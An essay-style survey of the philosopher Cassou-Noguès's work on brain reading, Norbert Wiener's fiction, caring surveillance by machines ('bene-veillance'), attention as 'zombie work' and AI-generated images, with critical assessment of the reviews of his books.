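In *Lire le cerveau* (dated 2011 in some lists and 2012 in others), Cassou-Noguès applied the method to the brain reader, a device people were trying to build that would tell what someone is thinking without their cooperation. The book moves between laboratory results, Proust and Alfred Hitchcock. The philosopher Emmanuelle Glon reviewed it in *L'esprit humain est-il soluble dans la science ?* (2012).

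One chapter deals with the "autocerebroscope", a device the philosopher Herbert Feigl imagined in the late 1950s that would show a person their own brain activity as it happens. If someone feels a toothache but the screen shows none of the activity that goes with it, either the person is wrong about their own pain or the machine's measure of pain is wrong, and it isn't obvious who should decide. In a talk in California, *Reading the Brain* (2016), Cassou-Noguès described a real version of the puzzle. The novelist Jean-Philippe Toussaint had exhibited a cabin at the Louvre in which a visitor wore an EEG helmet and read a novel, while a screen was supposed to show the images in the visitor's mind. Toussaint said that people would be able to see what was going on in their heads, and Cassou-Noguès asked why they would want a screen to show them what they could already see.

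Glon thinks Cassou-Noguès attacks the wrong target. The autocerebroscope belongs to the theory that each type of mental state is identical with a type of brain state, so that all toothaches share one pattern. Most philosophers gave up this theory decades ago. Many who still identify mental events with brain events say only that each particular toothache is some brain event. She also objects to his remark that neuroscientists care about "hidden thoughts" because of security applications, which in her view belong to politics and not to the science. She can't tell whether his book is about fantasies that neuroscience provokes or is meant to show that neuroscience is itself a fantasy.

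She is right about the philosophy of mind, and the last point is a weakness. But the old theory is more relevant to devices. Anyone who sells a lie detector based on brain scans has to assume that lies have something in common in the brain, and Glon herself calls this assumption awkward. American companies had been offering such tests since the mid-2000s, so Cassou-Noguès didn't just imagine the interest in security. Glon also takes him for a Cartesian who treats mind and brain as separate, which is hard to reconcile with the minimal embodiment of *Mon zombie et moi*.

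### Norbert Wiener's stories

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), the founder of cybernetics, also wrote fiction. The library of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) keeps his papers, and Cassou-Noguès found three unpublished stories there. He describes them in *N. Wiener et W. Norbert* (2013), along with two that Wiener published under the name W. Norbert:

- **"The Brain"** (1952). A gangster runs over a neurologist's wife and son. The wife dies and the son loses much of his brain. Later the gangster needs an operation, and his men kidnap the same doctor, who saves his life and lobotomises him. An accomplice pays the doctor 50,000 dollars. The patient wakes up, says he feels fine and makes it 100,000.
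- **"The Miracle of the Broom Closet"** (1952). An experiment works in one Mexican laboratory and nowhere else, because the scrap metal in the apparatus may be relics of Saint Sebastian.
- **"The Day of the Dead"** (1952, unpublished). A Mexican scientist gives a visiting American a poison that paralyses him but leaves him conscious, and then cuts him up. Wiener offered the plot to Hitchcock.
- **"A Scientist Reappears"** (about 1954, unpublished). Mathematicians at dinner in Haifa find a formula on the tablecloth that solves their problem. From the notation they work out that a vanished colleague wrote it. They trace him to a kibbutz, where his former assistant murders him.
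- **"Under the Stone"** (1960, unpublished). These are notes for a novel about child prodigies on quiz shows, which Wiener may have meant to write with Isaac Asimov.

Wiener put himself into several of his stories. His name means "from Vienna", and he gave similar names to the bearded, absent-minded Warshauer, from Warsaw, and the murdered Posner, from Poznań. He contrasts these characters with scientists who like money and comfort and have gone over to what he called "Megabuck science", the expensive and often military research of the post-war years. The contrast is consistent with his essays. After Hiroshima, Wiener refused to help with weapons, and Posner hides for a similar reason.

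Cassou-Noguès noticed that the sympathetic scientists in these stories do the cutting, which agrees less well with this. He connects it with an episode in Wiener's autobiography. Wiener's father was a vegetarian who kept the house full of pamphlets against vivisection, which both horrified and fascinated the boy. At eleven, already a university student, Wiener and some friends took a guinea pig from the laboratory, and he operated on an artery in its leg. The animal died and he felt guilty. Years later his psychoanalyst was somewhat concerned about these passages in the manuscript, and Wiener asked his publisher to remove them. The publisher preferred to keep them, and a few sentences survived.

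In a 1953 letter, Wiener complained that his age treated scientists much as psychiatrists treated patients with a lobotomy, giving them half-knowledge and punishing them if they thought about the consequences of their work. The scientist is the victim in the letter but inflicts the harm in Wiener's stories. Cassou-Noguès concludes that Wiener could say as W. Norbert what he could not say under his own name, namely that science itself mutilates what it studies, including the human beings whom cybernetics compares to machines. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles had already described the tension between Wiener's humanism and a science that undermined it, and Cassou-Noguès finds the same tension in the stories.

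Wiener's own words give this some support. He told a correspondent that he meant to write nothing that didn't express, "albeit obliquely", his real opinions. But the pseudonym concealed nothing, and Wiener said he used it to keep his light work apart from his serious work. He published the story of the guinea pig under his own name, so it is doubtful that he needed a double to confess it. The doctor in "The Brain" acts out of revenge, and "The Day of the Dead" began as a film idea that Wiener worked out with his daughter and a third person, so a nasty death was to be expected. The stories show that science and cruelty went together in Wiener's imagination, but they are weaker evidence that he believed the two go together in general.

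Cassou-Noguès is more convincing on how hard Wiener found it to keep fiction out of cybernetics. Wiener insisted that cybernetics was a science, and he despised most science fiction because it let readers think they were learning science. Yet in *The Human Use of Human Beings* he discussed sending a person by telegraph, starting from a story by Rudyard Kipling. He also thought people could learn more about modern technology from old tales about magic than from stories about space suits. One of his favourites was W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for 200 pounds and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Wiener used it to warn about machines that carry out instructions to the letter. In 1953 he worried that readers might one day mistake a piece of his scientific work for science fiction.

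*Les rêves cybernétiques de Norbert Wiener* (2014) takes "A Scientist Reappears" as its frame and prints the story at the end. The critic Jean-François Chassay, reviewing the book in *L'invention d'une science* (2015), admired it and found this approach to Wiener very original. Cassou-Noguès covers Wiener's life in two pages and keeps returning to the murder, as a detective would, to look for the contradictions in the man. The main one is that Wiener denounced the automatic factory for turning people into machines, while his own research helped to bring it about. Chassay sees Wiener as a symbol of a whole technological civilisation, which gives people useful networks but leaves them more isolated.

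Chassay also quotes Cassou-Noguès as saying that he leaves out information theory and the scientific side of cybernetics entirely. Chassay doesn't object, but this omission limits what the book can prove. Engineers took up Wiener's work because his mathematics of prediction and feedback was useful to them. Showing that his images guided what they built would require studying particular machines and the people who designed them. The stories are better evidence of how Wiener felt about the field he founded. In the 2013 article, Cassou-Noguès leaves open whether the idea of science as mutilation comes from Wiener's childhood, is one the rest of us share without knowing it, or is simply true.

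## Books on digital technology and generative AI

After his book on Wiener, Cassou-Noguès turned to devices already on sale and made films about automation with two artists, Gwenola Wagon and Stéphane Degoutin. Their *Welcome to Erewhon* (2018) is a web documentary that the Jeu de Paume, a Paris arts centre, put online in episodes between December 2018 and June 2019. Its city comes from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants destroyed their machines because these were evolving faster than living things. In the film, the machines have stayed and do all the work. On the project's website, robots shaped like baby seals look after patients at the end of their lives so that no human has to, and the episode *samuel butler* mentions "Caring cameras" at street corners. On his own site, Cassou-Noguès introduces *Technofictions* (2019) with the same city, whose people seem happy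 but have something uncanny about them. *Virusland* (2020) is both a book and a film, and its title surely refers to the pandemic.

*La bienveillance des machines* (2022) brings these ideas together. *Bienveillance* is French for kindness, and *veiller* means to watch over. Cassou-Noguès writes "bien-veillance", or "bene-veillance" in English, to mean surveillance for the good of the person being watched. For example, a robot that looks after an elderly woman has to detect whether she has got up, but its maker may also sell the data.

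In *The Bene-Veillance of Machines*, his English summary of the book, Cassou-Noguès claims that such devices change people at a "transcendental" level. Philosophers since Kant have used this word for the basic structures of experience, such as the difference between what I feel and what I observe. Kant thought these structures were fixed, but Cassou-Noguès takes from the philosopher Catherine Malabou the idea that they can change with the material world. He is therefore claiming much more than that phones change our habits.

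### The thermometer syndrome and the flat mind

His main example is an uncle, whom he first described in *The Syndrome of the Thermometer* (2016). The uncle looks for thermometers in chemists' windows, keeps one in every room and others in the garden, and often leaves one behind when he visits people. He is afraid of being too hot, and he reads the temperature to find out whether he is. Cassou-Noguès uses the term "thermometer syndrome" for relying on a device to learn what one would normally know by feeling.

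Apps that infer their users' moods from phone data do the same for happiness. Normally, my answer more or less settles whether I am happy, but it no longer does if I have to check my phone first. Cassou-Noguès then asks whether pain could become like a fever. People can have a fever without knowing it, and if they feel fine but the thermometer shows 39 degrees, they believe the thermometer. In the future he imagines, they would also need a device to find out whether they were in pain.

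Pain is a much more radical case than mood, because it is hard even to say what a pain that nobody felt would be. People have never had complete authority over their moods. A wife may notice that her husband is irritable before he does, and he may come to agree with her. A mood app partly takes over this role from friends and relatives, but the husband can argue with his wife and ask her how she knows, and he can't do that with an app that only displays a result.

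Cassou-Noguès also argues that these devices leave people with a "flat" mind. Freud distinguished the façade of a dream, the story the dreamer remembers, from the latent contents behind it. An app gives one unambiguous result with nothing behind it. If a man is oddly cheerful at a funeral, a psychoanalyst would want to know what the cheerfulness covers up, whereas the app would only record "cheerful".

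In his review *La Bienveillance des machines*, Roch Delannay (2022) describes another of the book's examples, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which drew up psychological profiles of internet users by scoring them on a few personality traits. A short fiction comes before each chapter, and the one before the chapter on flat minds compares neuroscience to palm reading. In both, an expert claims to read a truth printed in the body that its owner can't express.

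A device that fails to record hidden feelings can encourage people to stop looking for them, even though it doesn't remove them. This is plausible even to readers who have no faith in Freud.

### Accuracy and trust

Cassou-Noguès doesn't think the machines can do what he describes. According to Delannay, he holds that no machine can decode a brain and all the complexity of its thoughts. The devices have power over their users because of implicit beliefs and the authority people give to science and technology. So the argument depends on trust and doesn't require the devices to be accurate; the uncle, for example, would behave the same way if all his thermometers were three degrees out.

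This protects the argument from the objection that mood apps work badly. But the argument now depends on how far people believe their devices, which stories can't establish. Someone who installs a mood app, finds it silly and deletes it still lives as before.

Whether it is a mistake to trust a device also depends on its accuracy. If the device is usually wrong, its users need better information, and the harm is a familiar one, like that of bad medical advice. If it were usually right, deferring to it would be sensible, and the loss of first-person authority would be a problem even for well-informed users. Moods complicate this, because a person who reads on a screen that they are sad may become sad, which would make the reading correct.

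Delannay likes the book very much, but he objects that it keeps returning to belief and authority without directly discussing responsibility. If I believe what a machine tells me about my own thoughts, am I less responsible for what I do next? The companies that own these machines keep their algorithms secret, and he asks whether free software would make a difference. It might help a little, since outsiders could find errors, but most users would still have to trust the results.

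### Companion robots and synhaptic surveillance

The idea of bene-veillance comes from the chapter on companion robots. Pepper and Nao are humanoid robots from the company SoftBank whose only task is to look after their owners' well-being. Paro is a companion robot for elderly people. Cassou-Noguès compares a SoftBank video about Pepper with Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven", in which a grieving man questions a bird that can only say "Nevermore" and takes its answers personally. He uses the comparison to show how strange it is to expect kindness from something that isn't human. This kindness also has a drawback, since a robot can't look after its owner without recording what the owner does.

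SoftBank stopped making the Pepper robot in 2020, which meant that few people would ever live with one. Cassou-Noguès can reply that imaginary robots and manufacturers' promises also count. But he calls bene-veillance a key feature of contemporary technology, and phones and cameras are better evidence for that claim than robots.

His account of surveillance starts from Foucault's, which used as its model the panopticon, a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. The cells form a ring around a tower, from which a guard can see into all of them. The prisoners can't see the guard, so they have to behave as if he were always watching. Foucault thought that schools and hospitals trained people in a similar way.

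Cassou-Noguès calls the new kind of surveillance "synhaptic", because he thinks it is more like touch than sight. It differs from the panopticon in two ways:

- **It works with fragments.** Someone who enters a ballroom sees all the dancers at once, much as the guard sees all the cells. A screen full of small faces in close-up gives many local views and no overall one. Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari called this kind of seeing "haptic", after the sense of touch. In Delannay's account, the machine collects scattered data about a person and then puts the pieces together.
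- **It goes one way, even though touch normally doesn't.** The intangible man of *Mon zombie et moi* now has something like a real counterpart. Some museums have devices that let visitors feel an antique vase with no risk of breaking it or of cutting a finger on the rim.

The second difference is less clear than the first, because Bentham's guard also watches people who can't watch him. A better contrast is that the new surveillance needs no guard. Delannay notes that an algorithm now does what a prison guard or a schoolmaster did, and that the figure of the person who escapes has changed from the invisible man to the hacker who leaves no traces. Fear also matters less. A prisoner behaves well because someone may be looking, but the owner of a phone can be content while a program assembles a profile. According to the book's subtitle, digital technology transforms us without our knowing it.

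### Zombie work

Cassou-Noguès also asks how the owners of networks make money from people who are only looking at a screen. He starts with television. When a team scores, everyone in a bar turns towards the same screen. People online watch different things at different times, yet they keep repeating the same ideas.

He explains this with Wiener's notion of a cliché, a message that is more probable than others in its context. In information theory, the more probable a message is, the less information it carries, so a cliché carries very little. But it spreads easily, as what we now call a meme, and can become an obsession. In Cassou-Noguès's view, these obsessions are painful for people but good for the network, because they keep users connected for longer.

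The argument about work comes from a remark by Patrick Le Lay, then head of the French television channel TF1, who said that television produces and sells "available brain time". Cassou-Noguès prefers this phrase to "attention" because a teacher who asks for attention wants pupils to think, whereas advertisers want viewers who are easy to influence. He compares such viewers to the zombies in television series, who notice only the things they desire, not their surroundings or any danger to themselves. Nobody is naturally in this state, so programmes have to produce it. Viewers contribute their bodies and minds, so he concludes that they are working to make goods more desirable while other people take the profit.

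He calls this zombie work, which only requires the worker to watch. Delannay distinguishes it from the "digital labour" that the sociologist Antonio Casilli describes, in which users create value through their clicks and the data they leave behind.

*Eye See ‘NK Sehr Forreye Ame*, a later essay with text by Cassou-Noguès and images by Wagon, turns the idea into a story about another planet. The people of a prestigious continent called A. do nothing but watch videos, except that a few times a year they have to go abroad as tourists. There they say "Wow" when they see a car from an advertisement and "Boo" when their holiday flat lacks the right décor. The locals imitate them, and the value of things goes up or down accordingly. Manufacturers all over the planet therefore pay the people of A. to watch videos.

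The story responds to Karl Marx, who argued in his "Fragment on Machines" that complete automation would end capitalism, because value comes from human labour. In the 2022 book, Cassou-Noguès replied that machines might make all the goods while an army of zombies kept making them desirable. But Marx used "labour" to mean the work needed to produce a thing, and a successful advertisement may only move sales from one brand to another. Readers can agree that television companies exploit their viewers without accepting that watching is work in Marx's sense.

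### The contrast with a hostile AI

The book also offers an alternative to the familiar fear of an AI that turns against people and takes power. In *Parutions récentes*, a column on new books, Benoît Drouillat (2022) asks whether we should instead believe that machines are kind, or whether a "reign of machines" that take care of humans could upset our very identity.

In the book's conclusion, Cassou-Noguès draws on Butler to answer that technology has no consciousness or intelligence but tends to spread, and that humans help it to do so, much as the bacteria in our stomachs help to keep us alive. When a phone gets old and slow, its owner buys a more powerful one. Technology transforms people, he writes, but "does not destroy them by itself". In Cassou-Noguès, Degoutin and Wagon's *About a Film in Progress* (2023), Butler's machines have their own form of life, which people overlook because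 they expect it to resemble animal life or human consciousness.

This explains how machines could change human life without any machine intending to. It doesn't show that a hostile AI is impossible, and the words "by itself" don't rule out people doing great harm with machines. The catastrophe Cassou-Noguès has in mind is climate change, and because of it he advises people to turn technology off from time to time. He discusses neither regulation nor the risk of an AI catastrophe in his summary of the book or in the later essay.

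### *Les images pyromanes*

ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, after the book. The following February, Antoine Roux (2023) interviewed Cassou-Noguès about ChatGPT and fake news for the Swiss broadcaster RTS, in *ChatGPT and the Bene-veillance of Machines*. Another of Cassou-Noguès's podcasts is titled "Could AI Make Us Feel Good?" The thermometer syndrome makes this question hard to answer, because people who rely on an AI to tell them how they feel can't easily check whether it has made them feel better.

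His main work on generative AI is *Les images pyromanes* (2025), which he wrote with Wagon. They call it a theory-fiction, meaning that it argues through invented stories as well as exposition. The English edition, with 352 colour images, came out in April 2026.

In the book, two estate agents, Max and Norma, open an agency and use the Platform, an AI that generates images, to manipulate reality. Their profession suits the story because estate agents already use flattering pictures to sell places. Cassou-Noguès and Wagon imagine a "metafilter" that alters reality in general, much as an agent might brighten a photo of a dark kitchen. They think social networks are already turning into such filters.

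Cassou-Noguès and Wagon use the word "anarchive" for the chaotic accumulation of possible images. In the film *On The Edge of Time*, they explain that it combines anarchy and anachronism. The film follows a seaside resort from its first dunes through the heyday of holidaymaking to environmental disaster. An AI generated all the images, and each appears with its variants. An old photograph of a beach is evidence because the camera was there on a particular day, whereas an AI can generate a thousand equally convincing pictures of the same beach in 1960 without recording anything that was there. In the later essay, Cassou-Noguès also uses "anarchive" for the way generated material buries real newspapers, paintings and photographs. Another story in the book, in which the Platform steals the light from the history of art, may be about the same loss.

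The title refers to "pyropictomania", the pleasure people take in images of wasted energy. Cassou-Noguès and Wagon give the example of motor racing on television, where viewers enjoy the rivalry between the drivers on the surface but are really interested in the burning of huge amounts of fuel for no purpose. They think AI images work the same way. An image of a huge orange wave over a beach is impressive partly because viewers know that it took many prompts, or even a specially trained model, and so a lot of electricity.

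In *AI generated images induce a new form of life*, a June 2025 interview with Sophie Malibeaux on Radio France Internationale, Cassou-Noguès (2025) said that AI-generated images add to the environmental crisis while helping people avoid its reality. The data centres behind them use energy, water and rare earths, and social networks use the images to produce available brain time, which diverts people's minds from the crisis. In the essay he predicts a vicious circle in which a worse crisis requires more distraction, which uses up more resources.

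The first half of this is true, though he and Wagon don't measure how much the images contribute. The second half is harder to accept. Spectators at a motor race can hear the engines and smell the petrol, but someone who scrolls past a generated cat sees nothing of the data centre. Many people who do know about the electricity dislike the image because of it. Pyropictomania fits spectacular images best, such as those of fires and floods.

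Cassou-Noguès describes an exercise from his undergraduate course on generative AI. Half the students wrote a text by themselves and half wrote with an AI, and the class graded the results blind. He says that the AI texts were easy to recognise. One of them, on environmental ethics, listed many dangers to humans, and he was surprised that an AI text emphasised them so much. Then a student pointed out that it never mentioned that humans had caused the environmental crisis. Nobody else had noticed, because they all knew it already. This is a good example of how a text can mislead by omission, but it is only one text, and a different prompt might have produced the missing sentence.

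He and Wagon returned to spectacular images in "Le néo-romantisme des IA-images", a chapter in Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux's *Penser l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), which was launched in January 2026. According to a short review of the book, they argue that people make these images to capture attention, so the images have to stun. The term "néo-romantisme" presumably refers to the storms and shipwrecks of Romantic painting.

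### Writing and the automation of reactions

The essay is mostly about text. Cassou-Noguès compares writing to running, which also takes daily practice and goes best when the mind is partly absent. A runner who complained that he couldn't get into "autopilot" gave him the idea. He argues that asking a text generator for a text isn't writing, even if the generator might seem to be the perfect autopilot. The person plans a prompt, looks at the result and tries again, which is tiring in a different way and leaves no room for the hand to produce something unplanned.

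He also changes his mind about zombie work. In 2022 he thought that no machine could do it, because an ad blocker that "watches" a perfume advertisement while the user does mathematics doesn't make anyone want the perfume more. Cassou-Noguès and Wagon now consider people who let an AI write their comments and ask it whether to say "Wow" or "Boo". These people's reactions are automatic too, so there is little point in showing them the video, and by Marx's reasoning capitalism might collapse after all.

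This conclusion is hasty, because an advertiser wants sales, and a person who lets an AI write the comments may still buy the perfume. If the AI also does the shopping, companies will try to influence it.

Cassou-Noguès concludes that there are two possible futures. Either energy, water and rare earths run out before the platforms can produce enough brain time, or people face "decerebration", in which AI takes over every part of thought that a machine can imitate. People would be left with kinds of thinking that have no market value and that nobody can yet imagine. He asks whether he believes this and whether it is a little romantic, and answers only that we have a duty to be optimistic.

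The essay's strange title tests what machines can imitate. It sounds like "I think, therefore I am" when read aloud in a French accent, and Cassou-Noguès expected an AI not to understand it. ChatGPT understood all of it except the word "think", which he pronounces "sink". He wrote the essay himself, in French, because he enjoys writing, and then had an AI translate it into English.
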